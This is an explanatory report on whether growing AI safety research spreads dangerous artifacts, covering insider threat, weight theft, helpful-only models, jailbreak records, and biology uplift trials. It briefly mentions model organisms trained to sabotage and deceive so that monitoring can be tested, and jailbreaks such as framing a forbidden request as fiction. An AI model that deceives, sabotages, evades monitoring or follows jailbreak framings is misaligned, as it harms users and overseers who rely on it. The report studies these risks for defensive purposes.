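# Does growing AI safety research put dangerous models, prompts and know-how in more hands?

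## What safety researchers handle, and who counts as an insider

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, through their own faults or through deliberate misuse, and how to prevent it. Much of this work needs nothing hazardous, but some of it needs a model that answers every request, prompts that get past safeguards, hard test questions about weapons, or a model trained to deceive. Expanding the field may give more people access to such materials, and any of those people could leak, steal or misuse them. The same people also look for dangers before an attacker finds them, so it is not obvious whether a larger field makes the world safer.

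A trial from early 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, tested whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could help people make a known biological weapon. It gave 12 PhD-level biologists, none of them with expertise in bioweapons or biodefence, a version of the model without safeguards. They had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The grading rubric had 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. In the model's system card, the document a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 such errors per protocol, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an earlier model. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The trial produced useful information that would have been hard to get any other way, but it also gave a dozen people outside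 the weapons field access to a very capable model whose refusals the company had deliberately removed.

### Models, tests and attacks

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and keep training it without the developer. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic keeps its weights secret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats the theft of weights as a separate kind of harm because it takes the model entirely out of the developer's control, and the thief can then train away the safety measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than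 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth among the most important tasks.

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests and then put filters around it. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers want one because a model that refuses to answer a question about a toxin gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic gave this explanation in a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 (which has safeguards and is open to the public) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (which has none). Refusals lowered results in several biology tests, so the company took some scores from a helpful-only version, which still occasionally refused. Refusals also affected outside testing of an earlier release. According to *Claude Fable 5's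 Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the safeguarded model.

Developers now routinely remove safeguards for tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply the center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Anthropic thought that the version of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the other help available.

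The biologists' trial was a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help with serious harm such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In many such tests, the model answers a list of questions and software marks the answers. Others recruit volunteers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 participants had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either an unreleased model or a rival one. The models had aliases so that participants wouldn't know which one they were using. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that with so few participants a single outlier could shift the averages.

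Red-teaming, in which people attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses, is less structured. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other specialists tried to get the model to help plan a catastrophe and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. For Mythos 5.1, the company also brought in its own STEM fellows for the first time, so the work is not always limited to security specialists.

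A red-teamer attacking a model's safeguards is usually looking for a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. A familiar example is presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The red-teamer has to write down the successful prompt because the developer can't fix the fault without it, and that record then needs guarding too.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait so they can study that trait. The term comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice or flies. Most examples are mild. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to show bias on medical exam questions. One leaned towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another towards aggressive treatment when the patient was young, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients.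 They wanted to see whether tools for inspecting a model's internals would reveal the planted fault. Other model organisms are closer to what people fear. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic trains models to sabotage and deceive, to check that its monitoring catches them.

Researchers need more than a chat window to inspect a model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads answers. With white-box access, the tester can also see the model's internal activity and retrain it. Grey-box access, between the two, gives a limited view of the internals. Testers with deeper access find more faults, but a dishonest tester can also take more unless the developer adds safeguards.

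### Copying, revoking and ageing

This report counts all of these as dangerous artifacts because safety work makes or uses them and they could help cause serious harm if they left authorised control. They differ a good deal in how they get out and in what the owner can do afterwards.

| Artifact | Can someone copy it? | Can the owner revoke access? | How soon does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
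| Weights | Yes; the file is the whole model | Not after a copy has left | The lead over public models fades within months, but the copy keeps working |
| Live model access | No, though a user can save the answers | Yes, at once | When the developer closes the account or withdraws the model |
| Prompts, including jailbreaks | Yes; often a few lines of text | No | Quickly, if the developer learns of the prompt and blocks it; never against weights that someone already holds |
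| Test data | Yes | No | As a test, when models score near the top; any hazardous content lasts longer |
| Training recipes | Yes | No | Slowly, since a method often carries over to newer models |
| Know-how | Only by teaching it, but it travels with the person | No | Slowly |

Live access to a model is easy to revoke. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The company could cut off a single tester in a moment, but not anyone who held the weights.

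Weights lose some of their value with time. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones "in only a few months", according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, and a stolen model then gives a thief little that a free download would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this comparison marginal risk, meaning how far releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. But a few months can still be long enough to do damage, and a stolen model does not become harmless when its rivals improve. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people who can access the weights of highly capable retired models.

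A private test set may contain dangerous knowledge, or it may be kept private only so that models can't learn the answers in training. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used an unpublished task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Other test material is public, including a whole category of the chemical and biological tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic left out of the Mythos Preview card several tests on which an earlier model had already scored about as high as the test could measure, and it plans to retire another.

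A training recipe is the data, method and settings that produce a given trait in a model. Wang and colleagues show how easily one can pass from one group to another. They took 80 small model organisms that another group had published, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and trained new versions from the same starting model by a different method. The new versions kept more of the starting model's general ability than the published ones. Wang and colleagues then released the code, data and finished models for their own medical set. A rule about buying cars is unlikely to harm anyone, but a recipe for a more dangerous trait would be no harder to copy.

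Know-how is the least visible item in the table. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Developers can't take that knowledge back by closing an evaluator's account.

Biologists have guarded dangerous material for far longer than AI safety researchers, who are often compared with them. Someone must keep a pathogen sample alive, grow it in quantity and handle it without falling ill; the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters needed a supply of spores and somewhere to prepare them. A thief can copy a file perfectly while leaving the original in place, and each further copy takes no more effort. But a file about biology is further from doing harm than a vial is. Anthropic stressed that even a flawless protocol from its trial would leave laboratory work that is "difficult even in expert hands".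 That barrier is much weaker for cyberattacks, because the attack is itself software. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who could leak, steal or misuse what that access reaches. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term broadly, as anyone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, vendors and repair staff. Delaney and colleagues mention only employees and contractors. The broader definition suits safety research better because outside evaluators and trial participants handle some of the most sensitive versions of a model. The 12 biologists had access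 for 16 hours, and under CISA's definition they are still insiders if they learned anything worth protecting.

Insiders matter out of proportion to their number because most defences are designed to stop outsiders. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders already have legitimate access, so they don't need the elaborate break-in an outsider would. The problem is worse in biology, where the usual protection is the model's refusal to help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes insiders as a distinct risk because they get around verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. Insiders' access varies widely, from a trial participant who can type questions for an afternoon to an engineer who can copy the weights.

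An insider can do harm in four ways:

- **Theft.** The insider takes an artifact away, for instance by copying weights for a rival company or a foreign government.
- **Misuse on site.** Nothing leaves, but the insider turns authorised access to a harmful end. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. Live access, which was also what was at stake in the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, is enough for this.
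- **Careless leakage.** Someone loses a storage device or sends a document to the wrong address. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from plain accident, which it thinks organisations can reduce but never eliminate.
- **Well-meant disclosure.** The insider releases something hazardous on purpose and for a decent reason, perhaps to prove that a safeguard does not work or to let other researchers check a result.

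Well-meant disclosure does not fit neatly into the standard categories of insider threat. CISA describes intentional threats as the work of people who seek personal gain or have a grievance, and a researcher who publishes a jailbreak to force a repair may have neither motive. Such disclosure also differs from whistleblowing, which means reporting illegal or unethical activity inside an organisation. An employee can report that a company has skipped its safety tests without revealing a single dangerous prompt. These differences matter for screening, because a background check designed to find spies will probably pass both the careless colleague and the idealist. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's revised guidance gives more attention to hybrid and remote work, which changes how much control an employer has over access.

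### Three questions in one

Arguments about this topic tend to combine three questions. The first is whether the pool of insiders grows when safety research grows. It doesn't necessarily, because a university group that studies published models adds nobody to the list of people who can access a secret one. Insiders also have to be counted separately for each artifact, which is why Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many people can query a model, how many can retrain it and how many can access its weights, and to give another figure for versions with reduced safeguards.

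A larger pool of people does not necessarily pose more risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a head count measures neither. Delaney and colleagues break the insider problem down into means, motive and opportunity. A hundred new people with harmless intentions, narrow access and a model no more capable than freely available ones might add less risk than one unhappy engineer.

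Total risk also depends on the benefits of the research. A developer that misses a model's dangerous ability may release the model to millions of people, and Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outside evaluators more access makes such misses rarer. They conclude, cautiously, that the benefits might outweigh the security risks. If they are right, the danger from insiders could rise while the overall danger falls. The overall danger could also rise if the research finds little and a leak is bad enough.

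Views on the problem tend to fall into three groups. Some would give fewer people access, because each authorised person is another way for material to leak, and leaked material cannot be recalled. Others think that growth adds little danger or even reduces it, because much of what researchers handle is already public and they find faults before attackers do. A third group accepts growth as long as each person can access only what their task requires. Charnock and colleagues favour this approach for evaluators, with accounts that expire.

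## The case that more researchers means more risk

After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the US government paid for a large expansion of research on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and approved individuals may possess. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, thinks the expansion made another attack more likely. In *Biosecurity rules under review*, Dance quotes his 2009 call to "sharply reduce the number of institutions and scientists that have access".

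Ebright's reasoning starts from the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins killed himself before the case came to trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider, and in Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* Ebright calls every other person with such access "a potential source of an attack like the 2001 attack". He told the Associated Press, in a story on 6abc, that nobody could convince him that such a large group included no other disturbed or disgruntled people. He also expects deliberate infiltration. The easiest way for a terrorist group to get a biological weapon, he says in ProPublica's *Biodefense Program Poses Its Own Risks*, is to place a graduate student or technician in a US research project, and a larger field has more such jobs to fill.

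David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, made a similar argument about AI in April 2026, after a few unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Lindner said a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). "The more they add to this elite group," he said, the more likely the model was to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

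Lindner was talking about companies using a model to defend themselves, not about safety researchers. Wider access also had a benefit, since Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Lindner's inference that China must already have broken in is a guess. But his point about numbers applies to any group with access to something secret, including outside evaluators.

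### The arithmetic of a growing group

Let p be the chance that one authorised person leaks, steals or misuses something in a given year. That person gets through the year without incident with probability 1 − p. If N people act independently, all of them get through with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses a p of 1 in 10,000. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

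| People with access | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% |

While the chance of at least one failure is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people. It levels off as it nears 100%, but the expected number of failures, N × p, keeps rising at the same rate. Time has the same effect, so 100 people over ten years run the same risk as 1,000 people in one year. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, says of insider threats that events that are improbable on any one day "occur with high probability over time".

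The formula relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: that people go wrong independently, that they are all equally likely to do so, and that they all have access to the same things.

Insiders sometimes act together. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 people are 500 pairs whose members always go wrong together. The yearly chance of a failure falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, because there are only 500 independent chances of one. But each failure is worse, because it involves two people, who can get around a rule that nobody handles the material alone.

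People also differ in how likely they are to cause harm. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 have a p of 1 in 100,000, while the other ten, perhaps because they are in debt or hold a grievance, have a p of 1 in 100. The yearly chance of a failure is 10.5%, close to the figure in the table, but the ten account for nearly all of it. Adding another 990 reliable people would raise the chance only to 11.3%, while removing the ten would cut it to 1%. Reducing the number of people therefore helps little in this case unless it happens to remove the high-risk ones, and Ebright's argument depends on nobody knowing who they are.

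The least realistic assumption for AI is that everyone has the same access. If only 20 of the 1,000 people can copy the model's weights, the yearly chance of a failure by at least one of those 20 is 0.2%. The chance of some failure among all 1,000 is still 9.5%, but most of those failures would involve a saved answer or a shared login.

### When p moves with N

The arithmetic also treats p as fixed while the group grows, but Ebright thinks growth raises p. When a field takes on people quickly, he told Scientific American, average experience and training both drop "dramatically". In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote that pressure to hire guards quickly at nuclear sites can weaken background checks, lower standards and shorten training, and that overtime tires the existing staff. Interviews with guards gave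 some evidence of these problems at US nuclear power plants after the attacks of September 2001. If p doubled while a group grew from 1,000 to 5,000, the yearly chance of a failure would rise from 9.5% to 63%, compared with 39% if p stayed the same.

The value of p can also fall as a group grows. A small team may have too few people for a two-person rule, under which nobody handles critical material alone, and Bunn points out that a larger team can spare the people for one. A larger organisation can also pay for full-time security staff. If the group grew from 1,000 to 5,000 while p fell to a tenth of its old value, the yearly chance would drop by about half, to 4.9%. To keep the yearly chance from rising, p has to fall by roughly the same factor as the number of people grows.

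The risk therefore depends largely on whether oversight grows too. In Bioterrorism Watch's *Biodefense gold rush raising concerns as labs rapidly increase*, an expert named Pearson argues that expanding laboratories without strengthening weak oversight raises risk, and that any growth should bring a matching increase in the ability to reduce the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) accepts that each new laboratory adds to the total risk, but finds the increase hard to measure because it may vary with how well each laboratory follows the rules.

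Cutting the number of researchers can also change p. The virologist Peter Palese told Dance that many of his students avoided select agents because they didn't want to be bothered with the rules, and Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological weapons, warned on 6abc that stricter rules would scare scientists away. Those who remain are not necessarily the safest, and a determined infiltrator would put up with the paperwork.

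For AI, nobody knows p even roughly, and it must vary with the kind of failure. The unauthorised users reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. With 5,000 authorised people and a p of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a failure on any given day would be about 1 in 700. One incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that 1 in 10,000 is too low for careless handling of access. The same figure may be about right, or too high, for the theft of weights.

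### Why more guards can mean less security

One answer to Ebright and Lindner is to add people to watch the others. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against relying on this. After September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities, and Sagan argued that extra guards could increase the danger. Engineers make machines more reliable through redundancy, which means adding spare components that take over when one fails. Extra guards resemble spare components, but they affect one another, and Sagan described three ways adding them can go wrong.

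The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with Sagan's example of an aircraft. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops. But a fire in any engine can bring down the plane, so each extra engine also raises the chance of at least one fatal fire, by the same formula as before. In a guard force, an infiltrator is the equivalent of the fire. Each recruit strengthens the force against outsiders but is also one more person who might let them in.

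Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking: people take less care when they believe that others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar failure before Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew of Hasan's emails to a suspected terrorist, but neither was monitoring them because each thought the other was.

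The third, overcompensation, means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster once their cars have seat belts.

All three effects could occur in AI safety work. An outside red-teamer is a guard in Sagan's sense, looking for what the developer missed, but is also one more person who could leak a jailbreak. Ten testing groups may each assume another has covered the cyberattack tests. A developer might release a riskier model because so many people had looked at it. These are only possibilities, and Sagan's critics doubted the effects were strong enough to matter even for nuclear guards.

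Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on how shirking is modelled. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Under the at-least-one formula, the force's combined effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards, drops to 56% with five and reaches zero with six. Bunn instead had each extra guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85. Combined effectiveness then climbs to about 92% before declining slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right, but Bunn thought the many sites with large guard forces were evidence against the curve with the steepest decline.

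Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a security system that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. When the capacity to supervise guards stayed the same, infiltrators became more common, and security rose, then fell before reaching the target. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation supports two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though only under the assumption that supervision never grows.

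Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further than Bunn and thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that his exchange with Bunn had been mostly theoretical and had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

Bunn's other reply to Sagan carries over only partly to AI. Bunn argued that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among 20 makes little difference because the loyal guards can still win the fight. With AI, once one of 20 people has copied a model's weights, the honesty of the other 19 makes no difference. A two-person rule still helps, because it applies before the copy leaves.

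### When the most optimistic person decides

Ebright's argument is about people who mean harm, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a danger that remains when everyone means well. It arises when any member of a group can alone take a step that affects everybody, so the most optimistic member can decide for them all. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

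The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In the model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation, with errors on a bell curve), a single person gets it wrong 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group's average estimate may be very accurate, but someone will still take the step if the highest estimate is positive.

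Well-meant disclosure has this structure. Suppose 20 researchers know of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Nineteen would report it privately, but one believes that only publication will force the companies to act. Even if the harm from publishing were twice the typical error in researchers' estimates of it, so that each had only a 2.3% chance of wrongly judging publication worthwhile, the chance that at least one of the 20 would publish is 37%. For 100 researchers it is 90%. The 2.3% figure is about 230 times the 1 in 10,000 used earlier for insider failures in general. Bostrom and colleagues likewise observe that the more journalists have access to a piece of information, the more likely one of them is to publish it.

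The numbers are lower if the researchers talk to one another or share a professional norm, because their judgements are then not independent. A group can also avoid the curse without shrinking. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They could pool their reasons, take a majority vote, defer to an existing institution or each set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for four people is to act only when the step looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. Discussion is harder when the secret itself is the hazard, because the people consulted have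 to be told it.

Publishing a flaw sometimes does good, and in the model a larger group then makes it more likely that someone will publish it. If any one person can block a step, the bias is instead against acting, because the most pessimistic member decides. A company that let every reviewer veto publication would therefore withhold useful findings.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that their principle looks doubtful in light of history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong to do so. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from more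 independence. They suspect that modern science no longer needs that encouragement because it already rewards originality.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing: in rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. Some protection has appeared since then, because jailbreaks reported privately to a developer go through something like those later trials, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks posted online.

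### Hazards that research itself creates

Some critics of biodefence object that research may create new dangers, besides giving more people access to existing ones. Genetic analysis showed that the anthrax powder in the 2001 letters was a formulation first made at the Army's biodefence centre, and CISSM's *Killers in the Lab* concludes that the biodefence programme "risks creating the very threat it is meant to fight". Klotz and Sylvester argue that the race to develop countermeasures may have made a bioterrorist attack more likely.

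Gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities in order to study them, is a clearer example. Armstrong notes that a modified flu virus could escape, or that terrorists or state weapons programmes could use the published methods. When challenged, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. Armstrong thinks these ways of assessing safety suit ordinary projects but weren't designed for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Researchers who do hazardous work may also be poor judges of whether it should be done at all.

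In AI safety, the objection is stronger for some kinds of artifact than for others. A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak has discovered a weakness that was already in the model. An attacker might have found it anyway, although a written prompt saves the attacker the search. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, is partly new. Its dangerous abilities come from the developer's ordinary training, and such a version exists before the developer adds refusal training, but safety testing gives the company a reason to keep it running and to let more people use it.

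The closest parallel to a modified virus is a model organism. Most of those made so far would be of little use to a criminal, but that becomes less true as researchers plant worse traits in more capable models. They have good reason to do this, since a result from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Giving fewer people access would make a leak less likely, but the only way to rule one out is not to train the model.

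## The case that safety research adds little risk, or lowers it

Ebright and Lindner count every newcomer as an added danger. Their opponents can reply that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who already have access to powerful models, that much of what researchers handle is public anyway, or that the research prevents more harm than it causes. These replies are independent, and each is stronger for some artifacts than for others.

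### Researchers as a share of everyone with access

Safety researchers are a minority of the people with access to a powerful model. The rest are the engineers who train it, the product staff who build on it, the cloud staff who run the computers, and the partners and customers who use it. If thousands of people already have access, a few hundred evaluators may seem to add little risk.

The table uses the previous section's formula and its illustrative p of 1 in 10,000 a year. The last column shows how far everyone's p would have to fall to cancel the effect of 200 new evaluators.

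| People who already have access | Yearly chance of a failure | Chance with 200 evaluators added | Fall in p needed to cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 40.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |

The evaluators barely change the chance of at least one failure in the large group, but they make it five times as high in the small one. In both groups, though, they add 0.02 expected failures a year, or one every 50 years. The chance rises less in the large group only because some of the evaluators' failures would come in years when somebody else had failed anyway. The first row therefore understates the risk they add if each failure does its own harm. It is a fair measure if the first failure does all the damage, as when someone posts a model's weights online and a second copy changes nothing. The size of the existing group is more useful for deciding where security effort should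 go. Among 5,000 people, a slightly better safeguard for everyone would offset the risk the evaluators add, but among 50 the improvement would have to be drastic.

The larger starting figure applies to live access to a model that a company offers to selected customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply to use Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. An evaluator who uses Mythos adds one person to a group that already includes the staff of every approved organisation.

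The smaller figure applies to artifacts that have no customers, such as helpful-only models, unpatched jailbreaks and private test questions about weapons. For example, OpenAI lent the biosecurity organisation SecureBio an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Safety researchers may be most of the people who ever use such a version, even though they are a small share of the company's staff. A single study can also greatly increase the number of people with access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to leading models with the safety filters switched off.

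Few people can copy the weights of a secret model, and outside evaluators can test the model without joining them. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release by sending it queries over a connection to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic supplied some further information. More evaluators working this way would not increase the number of people who can copy the weights.

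### Material that is already public

A leak does little harm if the recipient could have downloaded something equivalent. This is clearly true of published test questions and already released model organisms. It is harder to judge for a model without safeguards, because the downloadable alternatives are not always as capable.

Free alternatives exist. In July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked the models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Two of the models were public versions that outsiders had modified to remove refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The researchers asked no follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

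Someone who only wants a model that never refuses therefore doesn't need an insider. But the pilot mainly measured whether models would help. It could not show how much more helpful an unreleased model would be, and removing refusals can also make a model less capable. The gap in cyberattack ability was still wide that summer. The British and American government testing bodies found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

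Hong and colleagues tested whether AI gives beginners much help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

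If a model with its filters off helps a beginner no more than a search engine does, leaking one would add little risk, at least in biology. The trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), reported that several people lowered their estimates of current risk.

But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

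The models have also changed since then, and four new ones came out while the trial was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that many failures had begun with bad advice. In the DNA task, 60 people with AI requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, in which case poor lab technique explains less of the failure. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the earlier advice.

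Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills. Another trial is needed to test whether newer models would help more beginners finish, and the METR author wants one about every six months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a future finding of fivefold uplift to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

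More basically, the availability argument depends on how much more a restricted model helps than a free one, whereas Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for work done at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and got a very different result. With AI, their novices were about four times as accurate as without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices mostly used well-known models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. So much of the help that worries people was already available to the public in 2025, at least for this kind of work.

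Anthropic's own trials come closer to the right comparison because they test one model against another. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists with the new model made fewer critical errors on average than those with Claude Opus 4.6, but the best protocol in each group had two critical errors. Anthropic reported that users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group, but the Opus 4.5 users had four days to do the work instead of three. Groups of ten or twelve people are also too small to rank models reliably.

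A newer trial, of Claude Mythos 5.2, suggests a bigger difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A stronger model evidently saves a skilled person more time than older ones do, but in these trials it did not produce a workable plan. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but doubts that tests of this kind would give warning of a model that crosses it.

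These trials all concern biology, but a thief could use a model's hacking skills without any laboratory work. Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released".

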